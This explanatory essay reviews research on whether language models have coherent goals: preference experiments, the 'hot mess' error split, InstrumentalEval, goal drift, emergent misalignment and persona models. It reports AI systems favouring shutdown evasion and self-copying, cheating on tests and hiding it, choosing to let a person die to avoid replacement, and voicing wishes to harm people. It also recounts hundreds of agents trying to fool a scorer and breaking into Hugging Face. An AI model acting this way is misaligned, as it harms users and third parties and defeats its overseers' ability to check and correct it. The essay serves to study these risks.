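The choices in all of these experiments were hypothetical, so a model that chose a kayak never received one. Economists distinguish *stated* preferences, which are what people say they would choose, from *revealed* preferences, which are what they actually choose, and the two often differ. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), by Gu, Wang and Han, compared the principles that models endorsed in general with their choices in detailed scenarios. For example, a model might say whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then decide whether to divert a runaway trolley. But the trolley was hypothetical too, so the second answer is arguably also a stated preference.

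Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make that criticism in *AI Revealed Preferences*, and designed experiments in which a model had to do whatever it chose. They gave 20 models from ten providers a choice between two questions to answer, two pieces of professional work to start, or a shorter and a longer version of the same task. For a given length of output, the models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, which means it would be chosen over an otherwise similar question only about one time in seven. Training a model to be helpful doesn't obviously explain either preference.

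More capable models again had fewer cycles. On the questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect downward relationship. Some of this correlation came from weaker models that favoured options in one position. Without the six most biased models, it was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the professional work, a similar exclusion shrank the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep the biased models in because choosing by position is incoherent whatever causes it. Mazeika and colleagues would count much of the same behaviour as indifference, so part of the evidence that coherence grows with capability depends on which interpretation is right.

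The match between stated and revealed preferences also depends on whether a model may decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) reports a much closer match when models could answer neutrally about their stated preferences and the researchers excluded those answers. When the models could also stay neutral in the concrete cases, they did so very often, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Forcing models to choose may therefore create some of the preferences that these tests appear to measure.

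Even a real choice doesn't reveal a preference by itself. In a game with several rounds, a selfish player and a generous one might make the same opening move because they expect different replies. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore combines a utility function with explicit assumptions about how the game will unfold. The same move can have different values under different assumptions, even if the player's preferences stay fixed. Researchers have to supply those assumptions, as they do with Armstrong and Mindermann's losing chess player.

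### Working for a preferred outcome

A utility maximiser works to bring about the outcomes it prefers, as well as choosing them when they are offered. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models do the same by asking seven models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either near the top or near the bottom of that model's own fitted ranking. Three other language models then compared the entry written for a high-ranked outcome with the one written for a low-ranked outcome, without knowing which was which.

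Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility didn't raise the win rate, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models wrote no better when the prize was saving 1,000 lives than when the competition had no stated prize.

These models were not doing their best for the prizes on offer. When Zhou and Ackerman kept the prize the same and added a plea about how important it was to perform well, quality improved in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. If a language model loses nothing by trying harder, a maximiser would already have done its best for any prize it valued at all. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't ignore it completely. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries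 written for no stated prize.

This gap between what models choose and how hard they work is hard to reconcile with a single utility function behind everything a model does. A paperclip maximiser would write a better essay for a million paperclips if it believed the offer, without needing a plea. The fitted utilities may still predict other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and some of the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A model's ranking of outcomes may therefore help predict what it will recommend, but it seems a poor guide to how hard the model will work.

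## When AI agents go wrong, do they pursue a wrong goal or act inconsistently?

Zhou and Ackerman's models chose some outcomes over others but worked no harder for the ones they chose. A system like that may also fail differently from a paperclip maximiser, which competently pursues a goal its makers didn't want. Researchers often describe the failures of AI agents as the pursuit of a wrong goal. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, writes that agents often pursue goals that diverge from their operators' intentions. But a system can also fail without pursuing any goal, as when a tired person absent-mindedly puts the milk in the oven.

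If an AI system has a wrong goal, people who know the goal can use it to predict the system's next failure, and copies of the system will tend to fail in the same direction. If the system acts inconsistently instead, one failure is a poor guide to the next, and trying again may fix the error.

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that the paperclip story assumes a "supercoherent" AI, one that consistently pursues a single goal. He described humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, as "a hot mess" of inconsistent and self-undermining behaviour. He also asked one group of people to rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group thought something was, the less coherent the second group tended to think it was.

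These rankings are only opinions, and a commenter on the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* offered another explanation for them. We judge a thing by what it does in the places where we expect to find it. More intelligent things are found in more kinds of places and do more kinds of things, so they can look less coherent than something like an amoeba, which does too little to contradict itself.

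### Splitting an error in two

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the idea to the test on language models. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the group. They gave a model the same question many times and used a standard result from statistics to split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* measures how much the answers differ from their average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by error, or the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts. It is different from having incoherent preferences.

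Suppose a question has four options and A is right. We can write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. We can then measure the distance between two answers by adding up the squared differences between their numbers. The table applies this measure to four imaginary models.

| What the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
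| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 33% |
| All four equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 50% |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

The model that always answers B fails as we would expect a system with a fixed wrong goal to fail. A model that guesses at random has an error-incoherence of only 50%, because its average answer is wrong too. The best model, which is right nine times in ten, has the highest error-incoherence because its few mistakes vary from one attempt to the next.

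For their main results, Hägele and colleagues used a different measure of distance, which compares the probabilities a model gives to each option. They report that squared distances gave much the same results.

### More reasoning, more scatter

The experiments tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all of which can reason in writing before they answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, tried to fix bugs in real software, and took safety tests with questions about topics such as being disconnected. In most experiments, each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

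Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, on every kind of task. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split attempts at the *same* question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were much less consistent with each other but about as accurate.

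A model's consistency can change while its accuracy stays the same. On the software tasks, the researchers recorded which unit tests, small automatic checks of a program, each attempt passed. Suppose a model passes half of the tests on average. Its error-incoherence is 0% if the same half fails on every attempt, and 50% if each test passes on half of the attempts.

Inconsistency may cause long reasoning as much as result from it, since a model whose reasoning has gone wrong may write more before it stops. When Hägele and colleagues allowed models to do more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

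Averaging several attempts also reduced error-incoherence. In theory, averaging ten independent attempts divides the variance by ten and leaves the bias unchanged, so if half of a model's error is variance, its error-incoherence falls to about 9%. Results for o4-mini followed this pattern with averages of up to 32 attempts. But an agent can't use averaging to correct an action it can't undo, such as sending an email.

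Model size had a less regular effect. Bigger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

The effect of size was clearer in a toy experiment. Hägele and colleagues wrote a simple program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface by taking steps downhill. They trained small language models of different sizes to predict the program's next step from its current position, then had each model descend using its own predictions, so that every mistake affected later steps. Both bias and variance fell as models got larger, but bias fell much faster. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, for example, total error falls from 10 to 2 while error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%.

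Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### What a share of the error leaves out

A LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, criticised this conclusion soon after the paper came out. It gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of the model's error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, even though it hardly ever misses its target. If that target is bad for people, the high incoherence score is no reason to think the model is safe.

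One of the paper's authors replied that such a model would still be much better to face than one with a large bias, because its copies would not all depart from their training in the same direction. This is a fair answer about goals that nobody trained for, but it doesn't help when the training itself aimed at the wrong thing, as the author acknowledged.

The post also objects that bias caused by a lack of ability is different from bias caused by a wrong goal. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is biased, but not because it has a goal involving Sydney. The smaller models in the toy experiment had more bias because they stalled partway down the bowl, not because they were heading for another point. So the experiment is good evidence about which kind of mistake disappears first as a model gets larger, but poor evidence about whether a large model will have its own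 goals.

The critic says the results on model size tend to go against the paper's emphasis. For example, Google's Gemma 3 models became more consistent with size on four of five groups of questions, and slightly less consistent only on the hardest group. According to the reply, there was a clear link between intelligence and incoherence in two of three settings. But those two were the survey of opinions and the toy experiment, and the results were mixed in the third, which measured real language models.

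Responding to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, Hägele and colleagues also conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that they had overstated some implications. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. Their revised summary describes the relationship between coherence and intelligence as "inconsistent" and the link between coherence and longer reasoning as their most robust finding. They did the research in the summer of 2025, so it doesn't cover the much more capable agents of 2026.

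The split also depends on what researchers choose to measure. Two chess masters may play quite different moves and both win, so their moves would show a lot of variance but their results almost none. In the safety tests with open-ended answers, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers differed, because there was no single right answer to compare them with. A model that pursued one goal by a different route each time could look inconsistent on that measure. The tasks with right answers avoid this problem, but a wrong goal might not affect how a model answers a science question.

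### Looking for the means instead

If instrumental convergence holds, researchers might detect an unintended goal without knowing what it is, by looking for strategies that would serve almost any goal. In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues published such a test, InstrumentalEval. Its 76 scenarios invite a model to use strategies like avoiding shutdown or copying itself. A second language model then labels whether each response shows "convergence", meaning that the tested model went along with such a strategy.

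The documentation for a later implementation, also called *InstrumentalEval*, gives results for GPT-4o, which graded its own answers.

| Type of scenario | Convergence, original software | Convergence, later implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Evading shutdown | 100% | 95% |
| Running multiple copies of itself | 77% | 85% |
| Hiding unwanted behaviour | 46% | 55% |
| Strategically appearing aligned | 64% | 36% |
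| Hacking computer systems | 0% | 10% |
| Deceptive behaviour | 9% | 0% |

The overall rate in the later implementation was 53.9%. The rate for appearing aligned fell from 64% to 36%, but these percentages fit a group of only eleven scenarios, so the drop probably reflects three changed verdicts. Chance is less likely to explain the high rates for evading shutdown. But GPT-4o only wrote about what it would do, and the scenarios were designed to provoke this kind of answer.

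Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, found that a short addition to the prompt could greatly change a model's convergence rate. One version told the model to prioritise finishing its objective and preserve its ability to act. The other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden, and forbade behaviour such as deception and resisting shutdown. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a convergence rate of 81.69% with the first addition and 2.82% with the second. The rate was lower with the second partly because the model refused more requests.

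A paperclip maximiser would keep its goal even if told to accept shutdown, whereas the Qwen3 model seems to have taken its goal from the prompt. Given a goal that made survival useful, the model proposed ways to survive, roughly as instrumental convergence predicts. When the prompt ruled those strategies out, the model nearly always dropped them. The test is therefore better evidence that language models can reason from a goal to dangerous means than that they have a dangerous goal of their own.

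Hoscilowicz accepts that the benchmark is small, that the judge is automatic and that prompt wording might affect the rates. He advises readers to ignore differences of a few percentage points, but a fall of almost 79 points is far too large to dismiss. He also points out that somebody could use two or three sentences to make a model more dangerous as easily as a builder can use them to make it safer.

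### Goals that wear off

An agent may deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied this tendency, called *goal drift*, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. Suppose an agent has instructions to cut a factory's emissions but must first earn money for new equipment. Once it has the money, it should buy the equipment, but an agent whose goal has drifted might just go on earning.

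In their *Technical Report* (2025), every agent tested drifted more from its goal when it had to adapt its behaviour over a long period and came under pressure to pursue something else. Some agents kept to their goals much better than others. Agents also became more likely to repeat patterns in their past actions as the record of those actions grew, and the researchers found evidence that this contributed to the drift.

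A utility maximiser that was making money as a means to its goal would stop as soon as the money no longer helped. A language model that has spent a long time making money may carry on because it has a long record of doing so. An observer could easily but wrongly conclude that the model had come to value money for its own sake.

In Hägele and colleagues' split, goal drift can count as bias, variance or both. It counts as bias if every copy of an agent drifts towards making money, but much of it counts as variance if only some copies drift or they drift in different directions. Either way, seeing an agent pursue its goal faithfully for the first hour would be weak evidence that it will still do so in the tenth.

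*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that used the original code, also argues that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals. It cites Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which even capable models could fail catastrophically over runs of more than 20 million tokens (words or parts of words). This fits the finding that longer work brings more scattered failures.

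### When training rewards the wrong thing

The strongest reason to expect consistent failures comes from the hot-mess paper itself. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far a model departs from what its training rewarded and how far the rewarded behaviour departs from what its makers intended. They chose tasks on which they thought the second part was negligible, but they worry that it will come to dominate where it isn't. A more capable model gets closer to what its training rewards, which reduces both its variance and the first kind of bias but doesn't correct a badly chosen reward.

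Reward hacking can therefore be very consistent. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to alter the tests every time, and its error would then be almost all bias. So Hägele and colleagues conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention, compared with the danger of an AI perfectly pursuing a goal that nobody trained into it.

The forum post *The goblins are the paperclips*, named after a side effect of one model's training, argues that a narrow reward can also change a model's behaviour in situations where nobody meant the reward to apply. According to the post, this requires only a reward and a network that uses the same parameters for many tasks, without any strategy or reasoning about instrumental goals. If so, a model could consistently do something its makers never wanted without anything like a paperclip maximiser's plan.

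Companies that train agents run into reward hacking. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which explains the most serious incident of this kind so far, calls reward hacking "a common problem in training and evaluations". It adds that persistence is valuable in an agent but can amplify misalignment.

### Seven hundred agents and a check that did not exist

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but over several days hundreds of them worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal-only research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents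 hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time what its agents were doing.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). When they say that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, they are mostly going by the parts of the agents' written reasoning that they read. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

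The agents were trying to pass their test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into by the permitted route, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Within hours of starting to share their findings, they had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they thought the scorer would read their work and fail them for cheating, so they spent the following days trying to find out how it worked and how to fool it. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

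OpenAI had never set up such a check. As METR understands it, the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

METR used AI classifiers to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. Each agent could have more than one motive. The classifiers labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, 44 as exploring opportunistically and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

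The agents' behaviour looks much more like the pursuit of a wrong goal than like inconsistency. Hundreds of them worked for days, divided up the labour and kept going when their first methods failed. Most of the tasks they set themselves made sense if they wanted to pass the test and didn't care how. Their main mistake was about how the test worked. Someone who knew exactly what they were trying to do could therefore still have been surprised by what they did, as with the medical AI that prescribed the wrong drug because of its world model.

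The number of agents that joined the attack is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because error-incoherence compares separate attempts and these agents read one another's messages. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined it, most of them after others had reported success. If each had decided on its own to attack Hugging Face, that would point strongly to something they all got from training. But the choice of target probably spread from a few agents to the rest. The tendency to cheat is better evidence, because many agents had begun looking for ways to cheat before they found each other. Hägele and colleagues would count a habit that appears independently in many copies as bias.

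Some details also fit an ideal maximiser badly. METR found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them, and hoped to find something interesting to share. Some made confident forecasts about the test environment from very little evidence, and other agents then showed that those forecasts were wrong. Although nearly all the agents were copies of the same research model, they didn't all do the same thing. At least one recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another recognised that the attack was outside the scope of the task but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

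Several agents also risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could only benefit the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this unless it thought it would fail anyway, as some of these agents did. An agent that wanted as many copies as possible to pass would have volunteered. The agents could also have been following a habit, since an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Other explanations appeal to the character a model has learned to portray. The agents' choice therefore has at least four possible explanations, compared with only two for the behaviour of Armstrong and Mindermann's chess player.

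METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so its report can't show which explanation is right. OpenAI connects the incident to training. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong post that quotes the company at length, lists reward hacking and persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the four patterns OpenAI blamed.

The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and interpreting the material too charitably. Hugging Face and OpenAI have confirmed the break-in, so the broad outline doesn't depend on this analysis, but the percentages and the stories about particular agents are less certain.

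Someone who knew that the agents were persistent and that a third of their tasks were impossible could reasonably have forecast that many would look for a way to cheat. The attack on Hugging Face would have been much harder to predict, because the agents were largely guessing that the company was connected to the scorer. Predicting that they would succeed would also have been risky, and METR found no sign that they had discovered a general way to fool the scorer by July 13, when its investigation period ended. An observer can predict the result of Deep Blue's games, though not its moves, but could have predicted only the aim of these agents.

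## Does treating an AI assistant as a character predict it better?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of a language model, and language models are first trained to continue text that people have written. Some researchers therefore try to predict an AI assistant the way a reader predicts a character in a novel, by working out what sort of character it is and what such a character would do next. Readers can do this quite well without assigning the character a utility function.

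*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this approach. A *persona* is a character that a language model has learned to portray. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They say the idea isn't new, because other writers have described language models as simulators of characters since 2022.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

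In *pre-training*, developers train a model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents, many of which are about people. Suppose that in one story a woman asks a colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what each person knows and wants. Marks and colleagues argue that models learn in this way to portray all kinds of characters, including real people, fictional people and science-fiction robots.

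A model that has had only this training is a *base model*, and it can already serve as a crude assistant. If someone gives it a transcript of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant that stops just before the assistant replies, it writes a plausible reply. In *post-training*, developers adjust the model to improve these replies, for example by rewarding helpful answers and discouraging harmful ones. According to the persona selection model, post-training mostly refines the assistant's character, so the user is still talking to a character, now with a much more definite personality.

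If an AI assistant is treated as a character, rewarding an answer in training should make the assistant more like the sort of character who would have given that answer. Marks and colleagues attribute goals and beliefs to the character, not to the network that portrays it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, compares this to discussing the psychology of Hamlet, who is also fictional.

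### Signs of a character

AI assistants sometimes talk as if they were human. When somebody asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and tends to reason worse when it does. Developers have no obvious reason to train for this behaviour, but it makes sense if the models are drawing on human characters.

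In another example from Marks and colleagues, someone wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, ending with "my secret goal of", and let the model continue. It wrote "making paperclips", then gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal, and think the model had learned from stories what an AI with a secret goal is supposed to want. A language model can now play the paperclip maximiser as one of its characters.

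Researchers have also looked inside the networks, often with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a network's activity into "features", many of which respond to a recognisable idea such as sarcasm or secrecy. Features found in a base model usually still work after post-training, and in one study fewer than 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in the network's activity that measures how much the model is acting like an assistant. The assistant lies near one end of it, close to helpful professionals, and the same direction already exists in the base model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can read emotional content from a base model's activity as well as from a post-trained model's. Marks and colleagues warn that features reused from the base model may be easier for people to recognise, which would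 make this evidence look stronger than it is.

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested whether a base model's probabilities contain information about which character wrote a piece of text, as they should if post-trained models play characters that base models already know. Amram told a small model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, so it should act helpfully. The model then answered everyday moral questions, such as what to do about getting $20 too much change. After removing any answers that gave the secret away, Amram used the base model to calculate how probable each remaining answer was, first given a description of the assistant as secretly harmful and then given a neutral description.

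With 30 answers at a time, this method separated the secretly harmful model from an ordinary one with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Amram simply asked GPT-4.1 which assistant had written the answers, it scored 0.48, and the model that had written them scored 0.36. The 0.94 is a good result for the persona model, partly because few other theories would have suggested the experiment. But the characters came from instructions, not post-training, so the result supports the claim that the two models share characters more than it supports the claim that post-training selects one. When the models wrote only sequences of numbers, the method could tell a model instructed to love owls from one instructed to love trains (0.96), but it couldn't tell a model with a secret wish to harm from one with a secret wish for friendship.

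### From insecure code to hostility

The main evidence for the persona model comes from a discovery Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, or trained it further, on a fairly small set of examples in which users asked for programming help and got code with security flaws they hadn't asked for. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Models trained this way have said they want to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

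In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and showed that it isn't limited to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and tested it on 44 other prompts. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields had no such effect.

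The rate of misaligned answers varies widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 unrelated prompts, eight times each. The model trained on medical examples gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the one trained on finance 34.5%, and the one trained on sports 27.3%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on insecure code had a weaker effect than training on bad advice, and *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, cites a rate of only 4.01% for misaligned code. These rates also depend on the prompts, on who or what judges the answers, and on how bad an answer has to be to count as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways, and that misalignment has no clear relationship with model size across eight models.

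A single utility function doesn't explain these results well. If fine-tuning had made GPT-4o value insecure code, the model would write more of it but would have no reason to recommend robbing a bank. If fine-tuning had instead given it the goal of harming people, it would have done better to hide that goal, because users are unlikely to trust a model with anything important if it says it wants to take over the world. Someone could still write a utility function that fits all of its answers, as Shah showed, but only after seeing them.

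The persona model explains the result as an inference about what kind of character puts security flaws in code without being asked. Suppose the language model starts out treating the assistant as 90% likely to be careful, 9% likely to be careless and 1% likely to be malicious. Suppose also that careful, careless and malicious characters would put an unrequested flaw in 0.1%, 5% and 50% of their answers, respectively. The table shows how the probabilities should change under Bayes' rule after one flawed answer and after two.

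| Character | At first | After one flawed answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| Careless | 9% | 43% | 8% |
| Malicious | 1% | 48% | 92% |

A malicious character would also behave badly outside programming, so the model becomes hostile there too. If the user had *asked* for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, all three characters might well have written it, so their probabilities would hardly change. This is supported by experiments in which researchers trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests to ask for it, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning works exactly like this calculation, but the calculation shows how the same answers can teach a model different things depending on what the user requested.

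Both Wang and colleagues and Marks and colleagues call emergent misalignment surprising. The idea that models simulate characters was several years old by then, but this explanation came after the result. It could also have explained the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code are careless or inexperienced, and if careless characters made these flaws as often as malicious ones, the assistant in the table would have ended up nine times as likely to be careless as malicious. One would have had to look closely at the flaws to know which result to expect.

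In a later experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Treating the model as a character helps explain this, because people who use such names are much more likely to come from that period. It is difficult to think of a utility function that would have suggested the result in advance.

### Finding the character in the network

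Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened those features. Ten features had especially strong effects. Strengthening the one they named "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to reverse the misalignment.

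Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models, and raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% by strengthening one of these features. They traced the features to web pages about villains, domination and similar subjects. Fine-tuning models on these pages did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on the same material rewritten as questions and answers did. This makes more sense if the model is learning about one particular character, the assistant, than if reading about villains is enough to make a model villainous. An answer in the assistant's own voice is much stronger evidence of what the assistant is like than a story about a villain.

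### Can a character explain too much?

Like the claim that every capable agent maximises some utility function, the persona model can be made to fit any behaviour, because a sufficiently inventive observer can find a character to match. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad example. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, as a consistent villain might, while others behaved harmfully but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. A defender of the persona model could say that the second group are playing a hypocrite, but this doesn't help with prediction unless somebody can say in advance which training will produce one.

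Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, offer a rival explanation, in which harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models from four families to fill in questionnaires while playing various characters. After harmful fine-tuning, the answers became more extreme and varied more when the same character was asked the same question again. So misalignment may partly reflect a weakened ability to play characters consistently. *Position* raises another difficulty. After fine-tuning on harmless preferences, 5.9% of a model's coherent answers were misaligned when the preferences were aesthetic and 4.5% when they were scatological. Both rates are slightly higher than the one the paper cites for misaligned code. A taste for toilet humour might suggest a crude character, but it gives little reason to expect one who wants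 to hurt people.

Philosophers who work on AI identity question whether a model has distinct characters to select from. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) accepts that the helpful assistant has a special place among a model's characters, but suggests that many of the others are too fleeting to count as personas because they have no stable, recognisable profile. It proposes describing a model's dispositions in a particular conversation as a combination of many traits, each present to some degree. On this view, fine-tuning might make an assistant a little more sarcastic and much more reckless without turning it into a character already in the training text. This seems closer to what the interpretability experiments measure, but it makes prediction harder because an observer can't fill in the missing traits from a familiar type.

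Researchers looking for a particular character may also prompt the model to play it. For example, a model trained to continue text plausibly may answer like an AI with a secret goal because the question sounds like the opening of a story about one. Similarly, a utility function that researchers fit to a model's choices may belong only to the character it was playing at the time. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted utilities for 500 tasks to one model as its usual assistant and in each of 15 other personas, then chose for further study personas whose preferences differed measurably from the assistant's.

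### Dangerous without a single goal

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, uses the idea of personas to argue about catastrophic risk. He first describes the usual argument that AI will seek power. A model trained on many kinds of tasks learns to seek power in general because power helps with most of them, and it then seeks power in the real world at people's expense. Amodei objects that this assumes a model focused on one narrow goal. He argues that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from pre-training, and that post-training can teach them how to do a task as well as what to achieve, so they need not work out their methods purely from their goals.

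A good accountant, for example, wants to reduce her client's tax bill, but she never considers forging receipts to do it, because she learned the proper methods of accountancy along with its aims. A maximiser of tax savings would consider forgery and reject it only if the risk of getting caught outweighed the savings.

Amodei thinks models will keep developing strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some will be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might rebel because it has read so many stories in which AIs rebel. It might decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or that it is in a video game that it wins by eliminating the other players. It might also have a power-hungry personality and, like some people, enjoy power for its own sake. None of these requires the reasoning that leads a paperclip maximiser to take over a steelworks, but the results could be just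 as bad. The behaviours would also be harder to forecast, because an observer can't derive them from a known goal.

In one experiment he describes, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in settings where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, seemed to conclude that it must be a "bad person", and went on to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic fixed this by telling Claude instead that it was welcome to cheat, since this would help the researchers understand the training settings. Anthropic has an interest in believing that it can make a model safe by giving it a good character, so more experiments like this from groups that don't sell AI models would be reassuring.

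### Something beneath the character

Yudkowsky and Soares think the character is a poor guide to the model's underlying drives. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online material for their book on the dangers of superintelligence, they argue that a model that truly wants to help people and a model with strange drives that happen to make it helpful would behave alike in ordinary conditions. The difference would show only in unusual cases. They compare this to human evolution. Our ancestors' desires led them to have plenty of children, but birth control made it clear that people never wanted to have as many children as possible.

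Yudkowsky and Soares cite many examples of odd and alarming behaviour as evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, apologised when a user caught it, and then cheated again in ways that were harder to spot. Chatbots have encouraged users' delusions, even though the same models will readily explain why this is harmful. In a hypothetical scenario devised by Anthropic, nine out of ten models chose to let a person die, or at least acted out doing so, to avoid being replaced. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a model playing a kind assistant need not be kind, just as a model playing a grizzled sea captain doesn't become one.

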